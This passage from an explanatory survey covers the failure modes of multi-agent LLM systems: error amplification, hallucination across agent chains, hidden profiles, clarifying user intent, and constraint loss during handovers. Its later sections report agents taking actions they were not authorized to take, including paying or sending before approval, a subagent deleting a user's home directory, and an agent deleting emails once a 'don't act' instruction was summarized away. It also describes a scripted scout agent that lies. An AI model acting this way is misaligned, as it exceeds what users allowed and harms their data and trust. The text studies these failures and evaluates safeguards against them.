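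The larger figures measure "trace-level" amplification, the extra work caused by failures between agents, estimated from the tokens in each run's log. Against a single-agent baseline of 1, hybrid systems scored 5.1 and decentralized ones 7.8. Kim and colleagues explain that an orchestrator can stop a mistake before combining the results, whereas independent agents pass their mistakes straight into the output. The term "amplification" doesn't quite fit independent agents, which don't communicate and so had no coordination failures in the paper's classification. Their high score presumably reflects duplicated and uncorrected work.

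Trace-level amplification is also a weak predictor of which systems succeed. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors such as efficiency, amplification by itself had no significant effect on performance, though it seemed to do more harm on tasks where the single agent was already strong.

Two other results are closer to hallucination. When agents checked one another's work, their factual error rate was on average 22.7% lower than the single agent's, and 31.4% lower on financial analysis. Independent agents had a rate 4.6% higher than the single agent's. Agents failed to use a fact established earlier at a rate of 15.8–25.2% in the baseline, 24.1% with independent agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator. An orchestrator can therefore reduce false statements, but in this study it didn't increase the number of tasks completed overall.

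#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong single agent leaves fewer failures to fix, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

The paper reports that this threshold was right in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In those 15, the best of four multi-agent designs beat the single agent when the single agent scored below 45%, and didn't when it scored 45% or more. But each score rests on only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of four scores will often beat a low single score by luck. The Workbench result doesn't fit the rule, since decentralized agents slightly outperformed a single agent that scored 62.9%.

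The statistical support for the threshold is also uncertain. The threshold comes from an interaction between single-agent accuracy and the number of agents, which is significant in the ordinary analysis (p = 0.004) but not once the researchers allow for similarities among results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

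The full model predicts success rates from 19 measures of the language model, the task and the coordination between agents. On configurations held back from fitting, its R² was 0.373, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A simpler model that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. An earlier version of the full model, fitted to 180 configurations on four benchmarks, had an R² of 0.513.

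The full model was better at ranking the designs, and it identified the best one in 87% of held-out cases. But it predicted that the hybrid design would win for all three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, and the hybrid won for none of them. A developer can still use the 45% figure as a reason to test the single agent first, but would still need to test the alternatives.

#### Hard problems and shared code

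Tasks that a single agent nearly always fails leave the most room for improvement. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents a shared file directory and no fixed roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, a team of agents solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working separately. Another task was to compress a program that recognizes handwritten digits. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

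These tasks are well suited to sharing because the agents can measure their progress. If one agent falsely reports a breakthrough, another can run the program and see that it doesn't work. Park and colleagues found that agents working separately may do better when compute is limited or progress is hard to measure.

Anthropic compared separable and dependent work more directly. In one experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The work was separable because one agent missing a flaw didn't affect another's search. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the forum group found were outside those assigned parts. Within them, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

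In the other experiment, teams of agents built a computer game together, so each agent's code had to work with everyone else's. All of the games were bad. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* similarly reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

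### A chain in which hallucination fell

Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that hallucination fell as text passed from one agent to the next, though we might expect it to grow if agents treat earlier false statements as premises. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question. Each later agent received the question and all the previous answers, then wrote a new version.

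The researchers split each answer into single claims and gave each claim a score from 0 to 1, based on how closely it matched a list of reference facts and on a language model's judgment. The answer's hallucination score is the average of its claim scores, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the claims are false.

In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third. Factual accuracy, which Jamshidi and colleagues measured separately, also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. They compared this with other methods:

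| System | Hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.417 | 79.2% |
| Single agent revising its own answer | 0.371 | 78.1% |
| Single agent with retrieved documents | 0.333–0.352 | 79.8–81.5% |
| Three-agent chain | 0.272 | 76.9% |
| Three-agent chain ending with GPT-5.3 | 0.326–0.338 | 78.9–79.1% |

The ranges for retrieved documents reflect two different sets of figures in the paper. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main chains and Llama 3 70B always wrote third, so Llama's lower score might come from the way it writes and not from its position. The last row helps separate these two causes because it covers two chains with the models in a different order. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the score was still 0.08 to 0.09 lower than when it worked alone, a little over half of the fall in the main result.

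#### Correction or removal?

Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. They classed 35.2% as corrected and another 19.4% as weakened, meaning closer to the facts. Hallucinations stayed the same in 21.3% of cases and got worse in 7.3%. Agents deleted 11.4% of the claims and "overcorrected" 3.8%, turning a true claim into an unsupported or distorted one or removing it needlessly. The remaining claims changed meaning in other ways.

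By this count, correction was three times as common as deletion. But factual accuracy didn't rise, as it should have if the agents had mainly turned false claims into true ones. The likely explanation is the scoring method, which counts a claim against the answer if it doesn't resemble any of the reference facts, even if it is true. An agent can therefore lower the score by replacing an unusual detail about Roman roads with a standard textbook fact. The fall in the score probably reflects some real correction, along with a shift towards safer and more conventional statements. The final text would contain fewer doubtful claims, but its claims would be no more accurate on average.

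#### Why errors grow in one system and shrink in another

The agents in these chains all had the same job of improving one answer to a question they could still see, so each acted partly as a reviewer. In the lease example, by contrast, the second agent's job was to calculate a date from the notice period, not to check whether the period was right.

Jamshidi and colleagues describe a chain with a simple formula:

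hᵢ = α · hᵢ₋₁ + δ

Here hᵢ is the i-th agent's hallucination score, α is the share of the previous agent's hallucination that carries over, and δ is the amount each step adds, for instance because the question is ambiguous. If α is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, a score that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.3, then 0.25, and levels off at 0.2. When α is below 1, the score approaches δ/(1 − α), so adding agents won't bring hallucination down to zero.

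An agent that reviews the text against the original question should have a low α. If an agent builds on the text without checking it, any false premise in it survives and leads to false conclusions, so the total number of false statements grows as if α were above 1. The chain study is therefore compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that errors spread less when an orchestrator reviewed the subagents' work. However, their trace-level amplification counts wasted work, while the chain study scores the claims in the text.

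A developer can encourage review by passing on the original question and documents with each result, and by asking every agent to check the premises it uses. This uses more tokens and loses some of the benefit of giving each agent less to read.

### When agents hold different facts

Dividing documents among agents also divides the facts. Suppose the tenant asks four agents which of two flats to rent next. All four know three good things about flat A and one about flat B, and each also knows one good thing about B that the others don't. Each agent counts three points for A and two for B, so all four would vote for A. Together, though, they know five good things about B, which makes B the better choice if the points matter equally.

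Psychologists call this a hidden profile. These agents have new facts to tell one another, unlike copies of a model that debate the same information.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on such decisions, including hiring and investment, with 400 trials per model. The agents discussed two options and then voted. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the groups' errors came from failing to combine the facts rather than from difficulty interpreting them.

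An agent may never mention its fact, or it may mention it and then give in to the apparent consensus. Anthropic notes that both happen in groups of people. More capable models did better in this test. However, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in a game where agents were instructed to help others and lost nothing by doing so, and found that the more capable models weren't reliably more helpful.

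If all the facts fit into one agent's context, the simplest remedy is to put them there. Otherwise, the program can have each agent list its facts and their sources before any agent states a preference, then give the combined list to the agent that decides. Even making sure that agents read their messages can help. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested separate agents for simulated users who had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the results were worse than when one agent served everyone. When agents could not order food until they had read their messages, this fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them did.

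#### The lying scout

Agents also need to recognize when another agent's facts are false. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it couldn't see. It relied on reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report.

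Newer models were better at judging whom to trust. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

#### Why a general dose of scepticism doesn't work

A developer might respond to the lying scout by telling agents to distrust any report that conflicts with what the others say. This would catch more lies, but it would make hidden profiles harder to solve, where the agent whose information conflicts with the consensus may be right. Telling agents to take lone dissenters more seriously helps with hidden profiles but gives the liar more influence.

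How much a report should count depends on its source. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds that a claim is true by the ratio

P(the source reports it, if true) / P(the source reports it, if false)

Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 against a claim before an agent reports it. If the agent is right about such claims 95% of the time, its report multiplies the odds in favour by 19, making the claim 83% likely. If the agent is right only 60% of the time, its report multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the claim is still only 27% likely. A general instruction to be sceptical reduces the weight given to both agents' reports, but the aim is to distinguish the more reliable agent from the less reliable one.

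The two experiments suggest that agents should be more suspicious of a report that conflicts with other agents' direct observations than of one that merely conflicts with the majority's preference. The lying scout contradicts other scouts about something they can all observe, while the lone agent in a hidden profile contradicts only the conclusion the others have drawn from their facts. This check won't catch a liar that invents a fact nobody else can observe, so an important fact from a single source still needs a quotation or other evidence. Anthropic points out that people have institutions for this, such as reputations, courts and peer review, and that agents don't yet have equivalents.

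### Testing a divided system

A developer can test for these failures on 50 or 100 jobs with known results:

- Give a single agent the whole job, with the same documents and total budget. If it does as well, the job doesn't need dividing.
- Change one fact in the first agent's output and count how often the false version reaches the final result. Count the new false statements that follow from it too.
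- Give a decisive fact to only one agent. If it never appears in the messages, the agents need to share more. If it appears but doesn't affect the decision, the deciding agent should have to account for every fact on the list.
- Have one agent report false facts that others can contradict. Run this test alongside the previous one after every change to the instructions, because an improvement on one may come at the expense of the other.
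- Compare the claims in the first and last versions of a text, counting the true ones as well as the false ones. If both numbers fall by the same proportion, the text is only shorter.

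## Finding out what the user wants

A verifier can check a flight's price on the airline's website, but it can't look up which flight the user wants. Suppose a researcher tells an agent, "Book me a trip to the conference." The main programme runs from Tuesday to Thursday. She hasn't said that her department will pay at most €900 or that she must be home on Thursday night. The agent books a hotel and a flight home on Friday morning, for €1,050 in total. Everything in its confirmation is true, but she can't use the trip because it is over budget and gets her home too late.

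More agents won't help if none of them has the missing information. When a user mentions "the conference", five copies of a model may all assume she means the main programme and overlook the workshop on Monday, where she is giving a talk. Their agreement shows that this is a natural reading, but not that it's what she meant. Different models may agree on it too, since they often make the same mistakes.

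Agents sometimes fill the gaps by making things up. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) tested agents that build websites from incomplete requests and found that they rarely asked about missing requirements. Instead, they wrote more code and added elements nobody had requested, which the benchmark counts as hallucinations. An agent booking the trip might similarly add a rental car.

### Turning a request into a list

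An agent can deal with an unclear request as follows:

1. Look up whatever doesn't require the user, such as the conference programme, her calendar and her department's travel rules.
2. List the plausible readings of what remains unclear.
3. Ask about a point only if the readings lead to different actions and a wrong guess would cost more than the question.
4. Write down the active requirements and where each came from.
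5. When the user changes her mind, update the list and reconsider every decision that depended on the old version.
6. Show her the list before doing anything that is hard to undo, such as paying.

For step 3, let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, L the cost of acting on a wrong one and c the cost to the user of answering. If her answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

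(1 − p) · L > c

If the agent is 70% sure that the user wants to fly home on Thursday, and changing the ticket costs €150, guessing has an expected cost of €45. The few seconds she would need to answer a question are worth far less than that, so the agent should ask. The agent may be only 50% sure that she prefers an aisle seat, but if she can change seats for free, it needn't ask.

The rule depends on the agent knowing when it is unsure, and *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) found that models struggled to tell complete software requests from incomplete ones. When the models did ask about incomplete requests, their performance improved by up to 74% compared with not asking.

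Suppose the researcher has now answered some questions, and then adds that her department will pay up to €1,200 after all. The list might look like this:

| Item | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive by Sunday evening | Workshop programme | Active |
| Be home by Thursday night | User | Active |
| No overnight trains | User | Active |
| Spend at most €900 | User | Replaced by €1,200 |
| Hotel 40 minutes from the venue | Agent's own choice, to stay under €900 | Reconsider |

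The case in the last row is easy to miss because the user never asked for a distant hotel. She has no request to withdraw, even though the reason for choosing one no longer applies.

### When withdrawn requests still affect the result

Intent drift is a failure in which parts of a request that the user has withdrawn or replaced still shape the result. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a benchmark called IntentFlux. The benchmark takes tasks that a program or another model can grade, such as writing code or querying a database, and spreads each one over a conversation in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. It includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

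On 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.476 out of 1 in the easiest conversations and 0.384 in the hardest. The easiest conversations had an average of about one replaced value and 0.6 withdrawn constraints, while the hardest had 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn constraints. The hardest conversations were also longer, at 37 turns compared with 13, so length could explain some of the drop in score.

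To check whether length alone lowered scores, Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the final requirements in the first message, then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. The model scored 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for equally long conversations in which the requirements changed. Length alone therefore did little harm overall. School mathematics was an exception, because the score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 whether or not the requirements changed.

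Newer models had the same problem. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, got full marks on 58–64% of 125 tasks when they received the final request in one message, but on 18–26% in the hardest conversations. In function-calling tasks, agents often used the new value but put it in the wrong field, as if "make it Thursday" had changed the researcher's outward flight instead of her return.

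#### Keeping the list up to date

StateForge, from the same study, automates steps 4 and 5. After each message, a model called a tracker updates the list of active requirements and removes any conclusions that relied on an old one. The program places this list just before the user's latest message, and a second model then writes the answer. A final check can send the answer back if its format is wrong. With Qwen3.5-122B on the 125 tasks, at medium difficulty, the results were:

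| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Changing conversation only | 0.367 |
| Conversation managed by rolling summaries | 0.354 |
| Conversation managed by compaction | 0.392 |
| Conversation plus StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Conversation plus a perfect list | 0.549 |
| Final request in one message, with no earlier conversation | 0.778 |

StateForge's gain of 0.100 has a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.171. Summaries may have helped little because they can keep both the €900 and €1,200 limits without making clear which applies. Even a perfect list recovered less than half of the loss, so the old conversation apparently still hurt the model's performance.

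StateForge has one model keep the list of requirements and another do the task. Its gain over plain conversation doesn't show that several agents beat one, because the plain conversation used fewer model calls. In a separate run, Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared StateForge with two kinds of plain recap that used as many calls and tokens. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, differences that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also trained a single 35-billion-parameter model to update the requirements in its own reasoning. Its score rose from 0.296 to 0.461 without a separate tracker, though it fell by 0.027 on requests that never changed.

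A poor tracker can be worse than having none. StateForge scored only 0.156 with a 2-billion-parameter tracker, while a 9-billion-parameter tracker did about as well as the full-size model.

Restating the request at the end may be the simplest remedy. In 100 tool-use tasks covering deliveries, shops and travel, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.594 when the simulated user's requirements had changed, and 0.720 when the user also repeated the final requirements before finishing. The share of tasks with full marks stayed at 19%, so the improvement was in partly correct results. If the system repeats the list to the researcher instead, she should get some of the same benefit with less work, as long as she reads it carefully.

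### Users who don't announce the change

In IntentFlux, the user always says what has changed, but real users may not, especially if the agent's question gives them a new idea. If the agent asks the researcher whether she wants to stay near the venue, she may realise that she would rather stay with a friend, but reply only, "Not necessarily."

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) includes such silent changes in its benchmark, Drift-Bench++. The simulated users also leave out requirements, give wrong details, rely on false assumptions or phrase things obscurely from the start. Each question uses up some of a user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. When too little remains, the agent can't ask and has to act on what it knows.

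These are the success rates on three sets of tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent. The lower half shows the rates after the user's intent changed.

| | No questions | Simple instruction to ask | Best of ten asking methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Retail customer service | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Airline customer service | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.5% |
| Shopping, after a change | 45.9% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
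| Retail, after a change | 33.3% | 56.1% | 61.9% |
| Airline, after a change | 28.7% | 40.8% | 40.8% |

Asking helped most in customer service, where the agent changes orders and bookings. Most of the benefit there came from the simple instruction. The last column overstates what a developer should expect, because the top score among ten methods is partly due to luck and the airline results varied widely between runs. Adding a record of the user's intent raised success by 1.5 to 2.4 points over the simple instruction, a small gain in the same direction as StateForge's.

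In the shopping tasks, only 36% of the questions asked under the simple instruction concerned a requirement that the agent still needed to learn, and the agent uncovered about a third of what the user had left unsaid. One of the more elaborate methods succeeded on only 45.6% of these tasks, a lower rate than when the agent asked no questions.

These problems also occur outside simulations. Zhang, Chao and colleagues examined 16,596 conversations with a commercial agent over ten weeks. Where two AI judges agreed, 23.7% of the conversations showed some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. Conversations with a mismatch required more tool calls and received lower scores.

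Like IntentFlux, Drift-Bench++ compares ways of handling a request rather than numbers of agents. Its results support asking questions and keeping track of the answers, which a single agent can do.

### What a second agent could do

In ChatDev, an early multi-agent system that Chen Qian and others introduced in 2023, agents play the roles of a software company's staff. Before answering, one agent can ask the agent instructing it for missing details, such as the exact name of a library the program needs. This can prevent a guess if the instructing agent knows the answer, but if only the user knows it, the instructing agent has to guess too.

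A second agent could instead question the user while the first does the work. It can concentrate on finding missing information, but it may ask about the wrong things. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tested how well models interview a simulated user about a piece of software. The models uncovered a moderate share of the requirements for content and interaction but almost none of those for style. For the trip, this suggests that the agent would learn the dates but not how much discomfort the researcher will accept to save €100. The agent may also stop asking questions before the search shows that every cheap flight leaves at five in the morning.

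Another option is an agent that criticises the list. It could notice that no available trip satisfies every requirement and ask which requirement she would relax. But it may add requirements of its own, such as by assuming that business travellers want refundable tickets. If it runs on the same model as the first agent, it will probably share any misreading of her request.

A critic is also useful after the questions, to check the booking against the list, because an agent that knows about the €1,200 limit can still exceed it. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would mainly help agents complete more tasks and do little to stop them from breaking constraints.

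A third kind of agent simulates the user, so the system can test a proposal without asking her. If the simulated user objects to a flight with two changes, the first agent may look for a better one. But the simulated user's preferences are guesses, and if the system records them as hers, the list will contain invented requirements that look real. The system should label these guesses as assumptions until she confirms them.

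Most tests of clarification also use simulated users, which often answer questions too well. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, gave their simulated software developer the correct solution and the tests, and they warn that it may be more precise and consistent than a real developer. A simulated user that reveals everything in reply to a vague question can also teach an agent to ask vague questions, so Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained their agent with a strict simulated user that gives details only when a question is specific and relevant.

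### A separate questioner or one agent that asks?

To justify a separate questioning agent, a developer would need to compare it with a single agent that is also told to ask questions and uses the same amount of compute. Few researchers have compared it with such a single agent, even without matching compute. In two studies that did, the multi-agent system performed better, but neither study establishes whether it would do so with equal compute.

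In *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), one agent writes code while another looks for missing information. On software tasks with incomplete descriptions, the pair solved 69.4% and a single agent solved 61.2%, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to an automated summary of the paper, the single agent had instructions to check for missing information at every turn and ask the user for anything missing. The abstract doesn't mention whether the two setups had equal compute, and the second agent presumably uses extra tokens to read the first one's work.

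The blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives further figures from the study. Without questions, Claude solved 54.8% of the tasks. The pair asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, averaging 3.06 questions on each of those, or about two per task overall. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4%, but it asked questions on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.71 questions per task. The success rates alone don't show this difference in the burden on users.

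The timing of the questions may explain part of the pair's lead. The single Claude agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, while the pair asked 85% in the early and middle stages. By the late stages, an agent may already have built a solution on a wrong guess. But a program could also interrupt a single agent early and tell it to list what it doesn't know.

*MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tests a system similar to the conference example. A supervisor and five specialists help simulated users with restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions. The supervisor asks general questions, such as how many people are travelling, and the specialists ask about their own areas. With GPT-4o, this system succeeded in 58.4% of conversations, compared with 52.4% for a single agent that could ask questions.

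Better questions explain only part of the difference. Even without asking any, the multi-agent system succeeded in 53.7% of conversations, slightly more than the single agent that did ask. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute this to each agent having a narrower job, but they don't report giving both systems the same amount of compute. Asking questions also shortened the multi-agent system's average conversation from 6.5 turns to 4.9, so a few questions at the start can save the user time later.

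#### When the baseline doesn't ask

Two other studies add a separate agent to ask questions but compare it with a system that asks none. They can show whether the questions help, but not whether a separate agent needs to ask them.

Deng and colleagues added a small questioning model to five different agents doing retail and airline tasks. They trained it to ask questions whose answers make the user's true goal more predictable. Its reward for a question Q and answer A was

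R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L

where G is the true goal, L is its length in tokens and x is the conversation so far. Asking nothing earns zero, and a distracting question can earn less than zero. The reward measures how much the model learns about the goal, which is slightly different from the rule in step 3. An answer can be informative without changing what the agent should book.

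The agents succeeded on 23.6% of tasks with no questioner, 23.0% with an untrained questioner and 27.3% with the trained one. The trained questioner asked 1.2 questions per task and the untrained one 2.6. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the two questioners raised success almost equally, from 33.3% to about 40%, but the trained one asked 0.7 questions per task and the untrained one 2.7. Allowing more questions raised success up to a point, after which it levelled off or fell. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found the same pattern in software tasks.

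Allaham and colleagues used a questioning agent to clarify 189 programming tasks before another model wrote a formal specification, a description precise enough for a computer to check. Depending on the models and the question limit, the share of correct specifications rose by as much as 6.3 percentage points or fell by as much as 4.2, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Raising the limit from three questions to ten increased the average number asked from about 2.6 to 7 but didn't improve the overall result for any pair of models. The second model seems to have left out some of the clarified details when it wrote the specification. A single agent partly avoids this risk because it reads the user's answers itself.

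#### Counting the questions

A fair test would give both systems the same model, total tokens, list of requirements and limit on questions. It should include a single agent that pauses at fixed points to ask for missing information, because the pause may matter more than the second agent. The program around an agent affects how often it asks questions. In *AM-Bench*, this rate varied about twice as much between programs as between models.

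The score should also penalise unnecessary questions. *HiL-Bench*, a test of whether agents know when to ask a person for help, combines two measures. Recall is the share of missing facts that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern one of them. The score is

2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that uncovers four of five missing facts with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, and it scores 14.5%. Trinh, Luu and colleagues report that agents with full information solved 80–90% of these tasks within three attempts, while the best agents that had to ask for part of it solved about 30%. Both single-agent and multi-agent systems could therefore ask much better questions.

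A developer can look for signs of trouble in conversations with real users. A question wasted the user's time if no answer would have changed the agent's next action. If the user has to correct the same detail twice, the agent probably isn't updating its list. If she often rejects the final booking after answering every question, the agent is asking about the wrong things.

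## Keeping to the request as agents hand over work

Once the researcher has answered the questions about her trip, the system has four constraints to keep, including her return by Thursday night and the €1,200 limit. Suppose the orchestrator briefs a planner, the planner briefs an agent that searches for flights, and that agent briefs another that makes the booking. Each writes its brief in its own words. If each constraint survives each handover with probability 0.95, and the losses are independent, the probability that all four reach the booking agent is

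0.95^(4 × 3) = 0.95¹² = 0.54

The booking agent therefore lacks at least one constraint 46% of the time. Lowering that to 5% would require each handover to preserve each constraint 99.6% of the time.

A program can avoid these losses by attaching the original request, word for word, to every brief. The booking agent then reads all four constraints, no matter how many handovers came before. It may still overlook some of them. If it applies each with probability 0.95, it applies all four 81% of the time.

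The cost depends on how much text the program attaches. Suppose four agents each call their model 20 times, and the program attaches a 500-token request to every call. That adds 40,000 tokens, or 32 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $8 per million tokens read. Attaching a 50,000-token conversation instead would cost $32, and requirements the user had since withdrawn might mislead the agents. For a long conversation, it is better to attach the current list of requirements, with the user's own words beside each item.

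Sharing everything can also expose private information. If the researcher must be home on Thursday because of a medical appointment, the hotel agent needs the date but not the reason.

### What gets lost

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured how often information was lost when an orchestrator delegated the building of AI agents to a coding agent. It traced the names of required input and output fields, because their presence in a brief is easy to check. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator knew a name that the coding agent needed but never passed it on. This figure is a minimum, because a name that arrived after the code was written was counted as a coding error rather than as a lost name.

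Restrictions on what an agent may do seem to get lost more easily than facts. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarize conversations that contained both useful facts and restrictions on sharing them, such as "for the coordinator only". They scored how much of each survived, from 0 (everything lost) to 1 (everything preserved word for word). Without a length limit, the restrictions scored about 0.80. With a 25-word limit, they fell to about 0.57, while the facts stayed near the maximum. An agent that receives a fact without its restriction has no sign that the restriction existed.

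The wording of instructions also affected whether agents kept information private. When private information came with a vague phrase such as "use discretion," the next agent revealed it in 38–73% of cases, depending on the model. Explicit restrictions reduced this to below 15%.

An agent can also pass on a constraint without presenting it as a requirement. In one example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company. The handover note mentions the approval but calls it a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and tries to send the document anyway.

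Sun and colleagues tested several ways of writing handovers, always starting from a correct finding that some action had to wait. Summarizing the work repeatedly weakened or removed this restriction in 97.2% of cases, and the final agent chose the forbidden action in 31.9%. Notes that left the problem for someone else to resolve weakened fewer restrictions (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%). These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because some conditions were designed to encourage the weakening and the final agent had instructions to treat the note as authoritative.

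Sun and colleagues fixed this by taking 64 notes, most of them damaged, and adding a full description of each restriction: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can resolve the matter, and what the agent may do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. It was 7.0% when they left out the explicit instruction to stop. For the trip, such a note might read, "Do not pay yet. The department must approve the total. The travel office can give approval. Until then, hold the fare."

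A single agent can lose constraints in the same way when its conversation becomes too long and a program replaces the early part with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies until the summary drops that sentence. When the user then asks it to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. A fair comparison should therefore include tasks long enough for the single agent to need a summary.

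### Supervisors finish more and overstep more

The 54% calculation treats every handover as equally risky. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, found that most losses come at the start. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions for later approval. An agent might have to prepare a batch of payments without issuing any, although it has the tool to issue them. Nobody tries to trick the agents. Averaged over five models, the results were:

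| Arrangement | Finished all the required work | Took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peers with no supervisor | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The first level of supervisors increased completed work by almost nine points over a single agent. The third increased it by only half a point, while unauthorized actions rose by eight points. Part of that rise may be because agents in the deeper systems had more opportunities to use the tools. At every depth, more than 70% of the losses happened at the first handover, so the orchestrator's first brief is the most important one to check.

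A strong model in charge of cheaper ones did especially badly. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role in a supervised system, it often weakened or dropped the restriction but took a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks. The rate rose to 24.9% when Sol supervised and GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, compared with an average of 9.4% when Nano filled every role. Unlike Nano, Sol apparently avoided reserved actions even when its brief no longer included the restriction. Testing each model alone would have missed this problem, since both stayed at or below 1% as single agents.

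Xu and colleagues link their results to an incident in July 2026, when a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project directory. A subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

#### Checking each action against the original

Xu and colleagues tested two safeguards. In the more successful one, a separate agent reads the user's original request and writes a rule for each tool on whether the system may use it now, only after approval, or not at all. Before any agent uses a tool, the program checks the action against these rules. The program stores the rules separately, so handovers can't alter them.

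This reduced reserved actions with every model tested. Overall, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 1.6 percentage points and used 6.6–19.3% more tokens, depending on the models. The program automatically approved every request for confirmation, so the test doesn't measure how often a real user would have to step in.

In the other safeguard, each agent passed the rules to the next and could make them stricter but not looser. This eliminated reserved actions, but agents that didn't know what later work would require made the rules too strict, which blocked up to 54.5% of the required actions and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. Strict rules in a handover therefore can't replace the original request. The safeguard also used 16.2–42.0% more tokens.

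### When a role displaces the goal

An agent can have the whole request and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the orchestrator tells one agent to cut the cost of the trip. The agent finds a hotel that saves €80 but is 40 minutes from the venue. The total was already within the limit, and the researcher now has to get up earlier each morning. Similarly, an agent assigned to find sources for a report may keep collecting them after the question is settled, leaving too little of the budget for writing.

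This is goal drift, in which an agent's subtask or role displaces the overall goal. It is hard to spot because the agent is following its instructions. A verifier that checks the agent's work only against those instructions will approve the cheap hotel.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from question answering. In one, an agent must identify an actress and then find out something about her. Its first search identifies her, but it searches for the same film three more times instead of moving on to the second step. In the other, a verifier accepts only answers that are beyond all doubt, so it keeps rejecting answers that already meet the goal. The searchers have to start again each time, and the system may end with a worse answer than it had before.

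Their remedy is a steering agent that watches the work as it happens. It has two steps:

1. After each new piece of work, the steering model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment about whether to intervene. The program reads the probabilities of the two words, so this costs only one token of output.
2. If the probability of "yes" is high enough, the model reasons at length and then intervenes. In a multi-agent system, it can add a note to a handover or send the work back.

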